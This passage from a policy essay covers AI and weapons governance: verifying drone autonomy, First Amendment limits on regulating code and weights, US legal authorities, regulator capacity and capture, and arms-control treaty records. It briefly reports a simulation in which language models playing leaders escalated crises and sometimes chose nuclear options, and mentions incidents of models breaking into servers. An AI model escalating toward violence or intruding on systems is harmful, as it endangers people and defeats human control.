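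His alternative is to check afterwards. The control station would record what the operator saw, the commands, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. A computer would turn the recording into a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single bit. A sealed device would store the hash with the time, and the drone would carry a matching device that records when it fired. An international body would collect only the hashes, which reveal nothing about tactics. Months later, it could ask for the original recording of a suspicious attack, compute the hash again and check it against the stored one.

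This is probably the best idea available, because armies already routinely record their remote attacks and the extra equipment would be cheap. But more than a decade after the original proposal, Altmann wrote that it still needed development and testing. A matching hash proves only that nobody changed the recording later, not that the operator thought about the target before approving it. And a drone that the army never registered would have no sealed device.

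Investigators can also examine the wreckage and the attack itself, which is the most practised approach. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) describes clues to whether a drone acted autonomously. A drone that can't receive commands almost certainly did, while one without a specialised AI chip probably didn't. If hundreds of drones react to events together within seconds, a person probably wasn't steering each one. Russia and Ukraine have each built more than a million drones and lose them in huge numbers, so investigators have plenty of wreckage to study. However, military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves.

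Reported uses of autonomous weapons have so far been hard to confirm. After the UN panel's 2021 report on Libya, the head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that the Turkish-made Kargu-2 had hunted soldiers by itself, and the question is still open. Small Wars Journal (2026) described a test in Ukraine, based on a claim by drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy, in which drones reportedly had authority to select and kill targets without human oversight. Ukraine's government has not confirmed the claim and officially says it doesn't field such weapons. If a developer's open claim is this hard to confirm, investigators would have little chance of proving a violation that everyone involved denied.

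States sometimes accept rules that nobody can check. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) at Uppsala University studied 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that 40 percent of the weapons they regulate have no oversight. Gubrud and Altmann count the ban on blinding lasers among the rules that states regularly respect, even though it has no inspectors. But few armies felt they needed blinding lasers, whereas many badly want drones that can fight through radio jamming.

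## Do governments have the legal power and the expertise?

Inspectors need legal authority to enter a data centre or read a company's code, and expertise to understand what they find. Most leading developers are American, so a lot depends on what US law allows. The main constitutional limit is the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and may cover the papers, code and large files of numbers that AI research mostly produces.

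### When code and research count as speech

The leading cases are about encryption. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he could publish it. Officials replied that Snuffle was a munition and required an export licence. Under the rules, "export" included posting the program online where foreigners could read it, so he needed the government's permission to publish it there.

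In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of the three Ninth Circuit judges sided with Bernstein. They held that source code, the version of a program that people write and read, is expression when cryptographers use it to share ideas. They objected to the licensing scheme because officials could refuse a license on vague grounds of national security or foreign policy. Officials could also refer an application to the President, who had no deadline, and no court could review a refusal. The majority stressed that they were not protecting all software. The dissenting judge thought source code was mainly a tool for building an encryption machine.

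The Ninth Circuit's 1999 ruling for Bernstein in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* binds no court today. The court withdrew the opinion that September so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government then loosened its rules and the larger panel never ruled. The opinion may still persuade judges in California, where several of the leading laboratories are.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. Officials let him export a printed book chapter containing such code but said an electronic copy might need a licence. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that courts should consider what the code does when weighing the government's reasons for restricting it. The government would have to show that the harm was real and that its rule would reduce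 it. The judges sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were valid, because the government had just changed them. The ruling on source code binds federal courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee.

A more recent decision gives programmers less protection. Defense Distributed, a company that publishes files for 3D-printing an untraceable pistol, challenged a New Jersey law restricting such files. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), the Third Circuit held that the First Amendment does not cover "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use". The company lost because it had not explained how anyone used its files expressively. The court refused to rehear the case in April (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won’t revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked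 the Supreme Court to settle when code counts as speech, arguing that the appeals courts now disagree.

A paper describing a new training method is clearly speech, and the code that runs the method probably is too, at least when researchers publish it for each other. Model weights are harder to classify. An article in Lawfare argues that weights only instruct a machine, whereas people use source code to express ideas to each other. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that fought the encryption rules, replies that restricting access to AI models raises the same free speech concerns.

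The Lawfare argument seems stronger for most weights, because people don't read billions of numbers to learn what the author thinks. But researchers sometimes publish weights so that others can study how a model works or check a finding. Under the Third Circuit's test, those researchers might have a better claim than a company that publishes the same file for customers to use.

### The hydrogen bomb article

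In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said all of his information was already public. The government asked a court to block publication.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), a federal judge in the Western District of Wisconsin blocked a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since building such a bomb takes a large industry, but he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid "blind alleys" and get the bomb sooner. He reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously infringe its rights, but wrongly allowing publication could contribute to a nuclear war, which nobody could undo.

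He also distinguished the case from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court let newspapers publish a secret history of the Vietnam War. That history was mostly embarrassing, and no specific statute forbade publishing it. The Atomic Energy Act did forbid disclosing bomb designs.

No higher court reviewed the decision, and a trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts. The ruling also failed to keep the secret. Other newspapers published it, the government dropped the case, and the article appeared in November 1979, according to the Free Speech Center's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. An AI paper posted online would spread much faster, so the government would usually have to learn of it before publication to stop it.

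### Licensing a product and classifying research

Mark and Scher conclude from such cases that the government could defend a licence for releasing AI models much more easily than a scheme to classify private research. Courts accept some licences that affect speech if the criteria are clear, decisions are prompt, applicants can go to court, and the government has to justify a refusal. To stop a publication outright, the government must show that publishing would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.

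Mark and Scher are probably right about licences for selling access to a model, which resemble licences for other products. A licence to publish weights and code online would be more open to legal challenge, because it would look a lot like the licensing scheme that Bernstein defeated. They also concede that safety tests may count as regulating the content of speech if they examine what a model writes, for example about biological weapons. The government would then have to show that it has a compelling interest and that the rule is narrowly drawn.

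In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let Congress forbid a group from training designated terrorist organisations in peaceful conflict resolution, without proof that an attack was imminent. The decision helps the government argue that preventing a future danger can be a compelling interest. It gives weaker support to a ban on publishing a model for everyone, because the Court was considering help given directly to known terrorists and left people free to speak independently.

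The doubts about classification seem well founded. A method that makes training three times cheaper causes no immediate harm, and most people will use it harmlessly. The judge in 1979 had a statute to apply and a weapon whose effects nobody disputed. An AI law would need similarly narrow categories, with evidence for each, to have much chance in court.

The government has easier ways to restrict research. It can require secrecy from its own staff and contractors, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Snepp v. United States* (1980), when it enforced a former CIA officer's agreement to submit his writing for review. It could also limit experiments, because courts generally allow the government more room to regulate conduct than speech. For example, it could cap the computing power a laboratory uses and leave researchers free to publish their findings.

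Even disclosure laws carry some legal risk, because they make companies speak. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes California as an early test case. Courts are usually lenient when the government requires companies to disclose plain commercial facts, such as whether a model broke into a server, but more suspicious when it requires opinions. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined hate speech and other contested categories. A duty to report incidents is therefore probably safer than a duty to give an opinion on catastrophic risk.

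### Powers the US government already has

LawAI's 2024 memorandum *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* examines ways to track and license frontier AI without a new law. It concludes that several existing statutes could provide parts of a tracking and licensing system, but not a complete one.

| Power | What it might do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, information gathering | Make developers report training runs and test results | Cannot stop a release |
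| Defense Production Act, allocation | Direct scarce chips to companies that meet safety conditions | Unused since the Cold War, and meant to secure supplies |
| Export law | Require a licence to send unpublished models abroad | Generally does not cover published software |
| Emergency economic powers | Block deals with foreigners or attach conditions to them | The threat must come largely from abroad |
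| Funding conditions | Make contractors test their models | Companies can turn down the money |
| Consumer protection law | Penalise unfair or deceptive practices | Works case by case, and fits weapons risks badly |

Lawyers disagree about whether the Defense Production Act, which President Biden used to impose a reporting duty in 2023, is a sound basis for regulating AI. Critics said the Act is meant to increase production, not restrict it. LawAI calls that objection legally dubious, while Mark and Scher consider the Act too risky a basis for AI regulation. The disagreement is smaller if the Act's powers are considered separately. Its power to gather information is broad, so a reporting duty has a decent chance in court, but nothing in the Act clearly lets a president block a model. Its main powers also lapse unless Congress renews them. LawAI gave the expiry date as September 2025, but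 the Pentagon was still threatening to use the Act against Anthropic in February 2026.

A little-discussed section of the Act might be more useful. It lets companies make voluntary agreements for national defence, with the President's approval, and gives them a defence against antitrust suits. LawAI suggests that laboratories could use it to agree on a pause or a pace for larger training runs. That would address the fear that a company that slows down alone will lose its lead, but the President would have to want the agreement.

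Export law also has a large gap, because it exempts published software. A company that posts its weights for anyone to download generally needs no licence, although it may need one to send unpublished weights to an office abroad. Whether using a hosted model counts as an export is disputed, as the June 2026 order to Anthropic showed. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the Commerce Department might argue that foreigners can copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers. But the deemed export rule excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though experts can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. By analogy, ordinary use of a model should not count as an export just because someone could copy the model that way.

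Emergency economic powers look even less suitable. The statute that grants them exempts "informational materials", which may include a model's answers and perhaps its weights. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, that the statute does not authorise tariffs, so judges may well resist other broad readings of it.

That decision fits a wider trend. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court required clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic or political importance. A national licensing system for AI would almost certainly raise such a question. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Mark and Scher therefore conclude that Congress must act, which seems right for licensing.

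### Staff, money and access

A new statute would still need people to apply it. Congress allowed up to $10 million in 2024 for the US AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI the following year. Britain's AI Security Institute had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff that year, but many worked on promoting AI or on other policy. In 2025 it also offered about €9 million over three years for outside help with assessing risks such as biological weapons and loss of control.

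Governments have difficulty matching what AI laboratories pay. Most US civil servants could earn no more than $195,200 in 2025, while leading laboratories often advertise research jobs at over $300,000, not counting shares. AISI has advertised technical posts at £65,000 to £145,000, which is high for the British civil service. According to Stanford's AI Index, fewer than 1 percent of new AI PhDs in North America went into government in 2021. American agencies have some room to compete because, as LawAI points out, the Defense Production Act lets them hire outside the normal civil service rules and pay more.

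An agency could review new models with a few dozen specialists. Suppose five companies each release six models a year, and each review occupies eight specialists for a month. Twenty people could do those 240 months of work if the releases were evenly spaced. If all five companies released a model in the same month, the agency would need 40. At $300,000 each for pay and overheads, 40 specialists would cost $12 million a year, which is more than CAISI's predecessor got but very little for a national government. The agency would probably have more trouble recruiting 40 good people than getting the money.

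Britain's AISI has strong testers, but it has tested unreleased models because companies let it. In the United States, CAISI's predecessor signed voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. The European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, and appoint outside experts to examine it, but the EU probably has fewer people than Britain who can do this work.

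American agencies are also slow to make rules. In the usual process for a major rule, as Mark and Scher describe it, the White House may review the draft for 90 days, the public may comment for 60, and the White House may review the final version for another 90. That is eight months, not counting the time to write the rule or answer the comments, and the models may be quite different by then. Congress could shorten the process, which already has exceptions for military matters and emergencies. A statute that fixed the procedure but let officials update the technical tests quickly might work better.

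In a 2024 essay, *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Neel Guha and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, considered disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. They found that each can fail because the technology doesn't allow what the rule requires or because the institutions can't carry it out.

Even a disclosure rule requires an agency with staff skilled enough to tell whether a company's account is true. A register needs a definition of what to register and goes out of date as developers change their models. Licensing requires officials to agree on what "safe" means and how to measure it, and it gives established companies a reason to influence what they decide. Auditors need standards and independence from the companies that pay them.

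Guha and colleagues also warn that the goals of regulation can conflict. For example, a company that checks its software for racial bias may need data on race that privacy rules discourage it from collecting. They prefer harmful-incident reporting and government-supervised private audits, because these let the government learn without first hiring a large staff. This advice still looks sensible after the RubyGems incident, provided the law defines incidents better than California's does.

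### Capture and abuse

A weak agency may come to depend on the companies it regulates, which economists call regulatory capture. The laboratories employ most of the experts, design many of the tests and can hire officials when they leave government. Mark and Scher suggest basing legal safety tests on industry standards, such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's own frameworks, because a court would then be more likely to find the rule narrow. They are probably right about the courts, but the leading companies would then be writing the standards for their future competitors, which could make capture worse.

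Other critics worry that politicians will use the agency against people they dislike. They have a good example in the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026), in *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"*, report that the judge found the whole technical case was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. The Pentagon gave Anthropic no notice or hearing beforehand. According to Mondaq's *The Orwell Card*, the responsible official emailed Anthropic a day after signing the designation to say that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. But Reuters reported that the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's other designation in late September, so a company can't count on judges to stop such treatment.

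Leaving the government without power also has drawbacks, because companies then make the decisions. OpenAI decided whether to tell RubyGems about its agents, and Anthropic decided that a model was safe enough for its staff to use. Companies often know more than officials and can act faster, but they have a financial stake in what they decide, and the people at risk usually can't see the reasons or appeal.

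Good procedure can reduce these dangers. Published criteria help most against favouritism, because outsiders can see whether two similar models got the same treatment. Rozenshtein called the June export order "standardless" and wants Congress to set standards and a process before the government restricts more models. Amodei had asked for protection against political favouritism days before that order.

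If officials must give written reasons when they make a decision, it is harder for them to invent a justification later. Deadlines stop them from blocking a product by delaying a decision, which was one of the faults in the encryption rules. An appeal to an independent court protects a company from mistakes and retaliation, provided the judges can see any classified evidence and the company's lawyers can answer it.

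Most of these safeguards protect the company and do much less against capture, because a captured agency approves too much and a company that wins approval has no reason to appeal. Officials should therefore publish their reasons for approvals as well as refusals, with dangerous details removed, and say who did the testing and who paid for it. Congress could also let outsiders challenge an approval in court. Competitors would sometimes abuse that right to delay each other, so it would need a short deadline and a requirement to show a serious safety error.

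## Have weapons treaties worked, and would one help to regulate other AI?

Supporters of starting AI regulation with autonomous weapons point out that governments have banned weapons before, sometimes with great success. Governments have also broken such bans on a huge scale, or withdrawn from them when war seemed likely. Membership numbers in this comparison are approximate because a few states join or leave most years.

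| Treaty | What it bans | Members | How others check | Known violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | New states getting nuclear weapons | 190, without India, Pakistan and Israel | International inspectors | Secret work in Iraq and Libya; North Korea left in 2003 and later tested a bomb |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Making and storing the weapons | Nearly 190 | No inspectors; members can complain to the UN Security Council | Large Soviet programme |
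| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Making, storing and using the weapons | 193, without Egypt, Israel and North Korea | International inspectors | Syrian gas attacks; poisonings that Western governments blame on Russia |
| Blinding laser protocol, 1995 | Using or transferring lasers designed to blind permanently | 110, including the United States, Russia and China | No inspectors | No confirmed use |
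| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | Making, storing and using antipersonnel mines | 160, without the United States, Russia and China | Members' annual reports | Yemen in 2011, reportedly Ukraine in 2022 |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2008 | Making, storing and using most cluster bombs | 110, without the United States, Russia and China | Members' annual reports | No known use by members |

The Soviet Union helped to write the biological treaty and broke it from the start. Around the time the treaty took effect in 1975, it was expanding a secret weapons programme, partly inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and officials blamed bad meat. Western governments got their first detailed account from a senior insider only in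 1989, when the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain. This history is evidence against expecting whistleblowers to expose a secret AI project. If each employee had had even a 1 percent chance of talking in a given year, the secret would have come out almost at once.

By 2023, inspectors for the chemical weapons treaty had watched its members destroy every stockpile they had declared. Syria joined in 2013, kept some of its weapons and used sarin again in 2017. Inspectors didn't prevent that attack, but international investigators established who was responsible. Few weapons treaties require such checks. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts over a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements since the Second World War, but only two other major arms agreements with them, on chemical weapons and on conventional forces in Europe.

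The landmine treaty has a different weakness, in that members can legally leave once they no longer feel safe without mines. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were doing so. All five border Russia, which never joined and has laid mines across Ukraine. Norway also borders Russia, but it stayed. Members can leave with six months' notice unless they are at war, so Ukraine instead announced that it was suspending the treaty, which the text doesn't provide for.

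### Which bans last

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, look for features that successful weapons restrictions share. They list 44 attempts to restrict weapons, from ancient Hindu laws against poisoned arrows to the ban on cluster munitions, and judge whether each restrained states. They don't set out a rule for choosing cases, and the list comes from Scharre's earlier research on autonomous weapons. Since it mostly leaves out weapons that nobody tried to restrict, it is better evidence of which agreements last than of how often states reach one.

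They conclude that a restriction's success depends on whether states want it and whether it is practical. States want one when a weapon seems horrible and isn't very useful, and usefulness matters more. A restriction is practical if it is clear what it forbids, armies can obey it, rivals can see whether others obey it, and few countries have to agree. Whether it is legally binding seems to matter little. In wartime, armies hold back mainly because they fear the enemy will retaliate in kind.

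Complete bans have lasted better than rules on how to use a weapon. Three entries on the list only regulate use. The rules on submarines and the landmine rules that came before the 1997 treaty failed, and the rules on incendiary weapons had mixed success. Scharre and Lamberth rate all four treaties that ban making, storing and using a weapon as generally successful.

Submarine warfare provides a good example of a rule that armed forces couldn't follow. Before sinking a merchant ship, a captain was supposed to warn the crew and provide for their safety. But a submarine on the surface was easy to sink, and it had no room for another ship's crew. German captains mostly obeyed the rule in the first months of the First World War, but by 1917 Germany had dropped it altogether.

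The ICRC's two-tier proposal for autonomous weapons combines a ban on weapons that target people, which resembles the complete bans, with limits on how armies use other autonomous weapons, which resemble the submarine rules. The ban would probably last longer than the limits, because an army whose enemy was jamming its radio links would soon be under pressure to send drones out unsupervised.

A few of the ratings are generous. The biological weapons treaty is rated "generally successful, with some exceptions", though one exception was among the largest biological weapons programmes in history. The landmine treaty gets the same rating, which was easier to defend before several members moved to leave in 2025. Scharre and Lamberth did warn that Finland and Ukraine had talked of leaving. It is also hard to know whether a treaty restrained anyone, since some states probably gave up weapons they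 had no plans to use.

### How autonomous weapons score

Scharre and Lamberth think a ban on all military AI is unworkable but that limits on particular uses may be possible. They don't rate autonomous weapons separately, but it is fairly easy to apply their criteria:

| | Blinding lasers | Autonomous weapons that target people | AI that decides to launch nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | Low, since legal lasers can dazzle an enemy temporarily | High, especially where jamming cuts radio links | Low |
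| Perceived horror | High | High | Very high |
| Clear line | Yes | Fairly clear | Clear for the launch order, unclear for advice |
| Can rivals check? | Partly, from injuries | Hardly | Hardly |
| States that must agree | Those with advanced lasers | Dozens, and armed groups can build crude versions | Nine |

On these criteria, autonomous weapons that target people are much harder to ban than blinding lasers, the precedent campaigners often cite. They do carry a stigma, but they are useful and becoming more so.

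A ban is easier to check if it covers something visible instead of software. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that states worried about swarms of small antipersonnel drones could prohibit all small armed drones, however simple. Cold War negotiators did something similar when they limited whole classes of missile because they couldn't easily tell which ones carried nuclear warheads. But it is hard to imagine Russia or Ukraine agreeing to such a drone ban now.

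Later writers disagree about whether arms control suits AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* argues that arms control is unprepared for frontier models, because inspectors have nothing to measure that experts on both sides would accept as proof. It also suggests that it may be too early for formal limits, and that rivals could begin with confidence-building measures, such as telling each other more about their military AI research. Scharre himself discussed the dangers of applying traditional arms control ideas to AI in Carnegie Council's *AI & Warfare* (2024).

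*Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, is more hopeful. It argues that people overstate the problem of fast technical change, because armies take years to absorb a new technology and an agreement would have time to make a difference. That may be right for nuclear command, where change is slow, but it is less convincing for drones in Ukraine, whose makers can change their software within weeks.

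### Consensus or a treaty among the willing

Campaigners can keep seeking consensus in the CCW, or negotiate elsewhere with whoever is willing. Governments have tried both routes for several weapons.

| Weapon | Result in the CCW | Result among willing states |
|---|---|---|
| Antipersonnel mines | Rules on use in 1980, tightened in 1996 | Ban in 1997, 14 months after Canada proposed it |
| Blinding lasers | Ban in 1995 | None needed |
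| Cluster munitions | None, after talks failed in 2011 | Ban in 2008, 22 months after Norway began the talks |
| Autonomous weapons | Talks since 2014, with a draft due by 2028 | None so far |

The CCW, which works by consensus, produced a good treaty on blinding lasers, weapons the major powers were willing to give up. When weapons are more useful, Scharre and Lamberth observe, members water down the text until nobody objects. Only 14 countries supported a ban on landmines when the CCW discussed them in 1995, but two years later 122 signed a ban negotiated outside the CCW. Campaigners count 98 states as open to a treaty on autonomous weapons, which would be enough to begin negotiating one the same way.

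A treaty among only the willing countries would still leave out the ones that matter most. A treaty can influence countries outside it to some extent. In 2014, for example, the United States promised not to use antipersonnel mines outside the Korean Peninsula. But it gave Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and antipersonnel mines in 2024, so its restraint weakened when an ally needed the weapons.

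The willing states should probably go ahead with a treaty on weapons that target people, even without Russia and the United States. It would bind their own armies and give them a common definition, and it could be ready years before those two countries agree to one. They should expect some members to leave if war comes close, as some left the landmine treaty.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

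If narrow limits are easier to agree on, keeping the decision to launch nuclear weapons under human control should be one of the easiest. On 16 November 2024, President Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, note that the United States, Britain and France had already made a similar promise.

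So two rivals agreed on one sentence while the CCW was in its eleventh year of talks. But they gave up very little by agreeing, since neither had said it wanted to let a computer start a nuclear war. The Lima statement is also narrow, covering only the decision to use nuclear weapons. At The Hague in February 2023, the State Department had proposed human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*. That would also have covered warnings of an attack and the options that staff give a president.

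The difference matters because armed forces are adding AI to the earlier steps. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the commander of US nuclear forces as saying in March 2026 that AI was now "integral" to their mission. A president who must decide within minutes may simply trust what the system recommends. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* describes a 2024 experiment in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. The models are now old and the crises were only simulated, but the results are a good reason to care about AI advice as well as AI decisions.

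Little has followed from the Lima statement. The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a group of US and Chinese security experts proposed safeguards for military AI that build on the statement. The group's work helps inform official talks but can't commit either government, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reports that in December, 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons urged the nuclear powers to keep their weapons under human control.

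Perry World House finds that the nuclear powers themselves have made no formal commitment. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) reports that they have also held no sustained talks on how to apply the principle. The association's director, Daryl Kimball, wants a binding agreement if possible, and technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. Governments would first have to agree on what "human control" means, and SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) found that they disagree. Scharre and Lamberth add that a rival probably couldn't observe whether a country was keeping such a promise.

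A narrow limit was therefore easier to state, but two years later there is still no way to enforce it. Poor relations between the nuclear powers are partly to blame. The last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear forces expired in February 2026, and that year's review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed text.

### Civil rules came first

Governments passed laws on civil AI before agreeing on weapons, so they don't need a weapons treaty to regulate other AI. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024. China published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023 and put them into force that August. California took about nine months to pass S.B. 53. The weapons talks will have lasted 14 years by the time the CCW's experts are due to finish their draft.

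Most of those laws needed the approval of only one legislature or government, so comparing them with treaties is a little unfair. The Council of Europe's AI treaty is a closer match. It took only about two years to negotiate, from 2022 to 2024, but it left out national defence, and neither Russia nor China took part. The landmine treaty was also quick, and it too went ahead without the major military powers. Speed seems to depend more on who has to agree than on whether the subject is military.

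At the UN, governing autonomous weapons attracts more support than governing non-military AI. In December 2025, 164 states voted for the General Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons. On 25 November 2026, a UN committee approved a draft on the governance of non-military AI by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after objections from the United States and the EU, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*. But support also depends heavily on wording, since the Assembly adopted a milder resolution on non-military AI in March 2024 without a vote.

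UN Secretary-General António Guterres isn't waiting for a weapons treaty to seek wider rules on AI. On 23 November 2026, two days after the Geneva conference ended, he called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. Governments are about to miss his earlier deadline of 2026 for weapons rules, so his deadlines are better read as appeals than as forecasts.

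### Would a weapons treaty lead to anything else?

Supporters of starting with weapons expect a treaty to make later agreements easier. Negotiators would get to know each other, governments would hire experts, and inspectors could test methods such as sealed recorders on drones. Scharre and Lamberth lend this some support, finding that arms control often builds on earlier arms control. The landmine ban probably made the cluster munitions ban possible, and the bans on chemical and biological weapons drew on a much older taboo against poison.

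In those examples, however, one weapons ban led to another. Treaties that also cover civilian industry are better evidence. Chemical weapons inspectors visit ordinary chemical plants, and nuclear inspectors visit civilian power stations, because civilian plants can make the ingredients of a weapon and inspectors can look for those ingredients.

An autonomous drone can run on a small chip, without a frontier model or a large data centre, so inspectors who learned to examine drones would learn little about training runs. They would learn more from examining military systems that use frontier models to plan attacks, but the ICRC's proposal leaves out software that only recommends targets to a human.

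The biological weapons treaty, in force since 1975, bans weapons but permits peaceful research. By 2014 it had still not produced an international system for reviewing risky civilian research, so US officials had to rely on domestic rules and funding conditions in the 2011 and 2014 disputes over risky virus research. A treaty on autonomous weapons could easily leave general-purpose AI research without international review too.

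Belfield instead proposes that countries first regulate their own frontier developers, then create an international agency to check those rules, and finally let only countries that pass its checks import the most advanced chips. He argues that chips are even better suited to such controls than nuclear materials. Each dual-use item that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. His plan deals directly with frontier models, which a weapons treaty would not. However, he expects it to take years or decades, and cheaper training methods would weaken it.

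Negotiating a weapons treaty may not compete much with regulating other AI, since disarmament diplomats and AI regulators mostly work in different offices. Governments could still use a treaty as an excuse to put off other rules, but there is no sign of that yet.

A weapons treaty among willing states would let researchers partly test whether it helps to regulate other AI. They could see whether its members agreed on rules for frontier models sooner than countries that stayed out, and whether they reused the treaty's staff or inspection methods. Members would probably already be more supportive of AI rules, so a fair comparison would need to match them with nonmembers that had similar laws and voting records before the treaty.

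The United States and China could provide a better test of whether a narrow military limit can lead to broader agreements. If they turned the Lima sentence into a formal commitment, and the same officials then agreed to warn each other about dangerous incidents involving frontier models, that would be good evidence that it can. If they agreed on frontier models first, a weapons treaty would clearly not have been necessary for that step, though it might still be worth having for the people it would protect.
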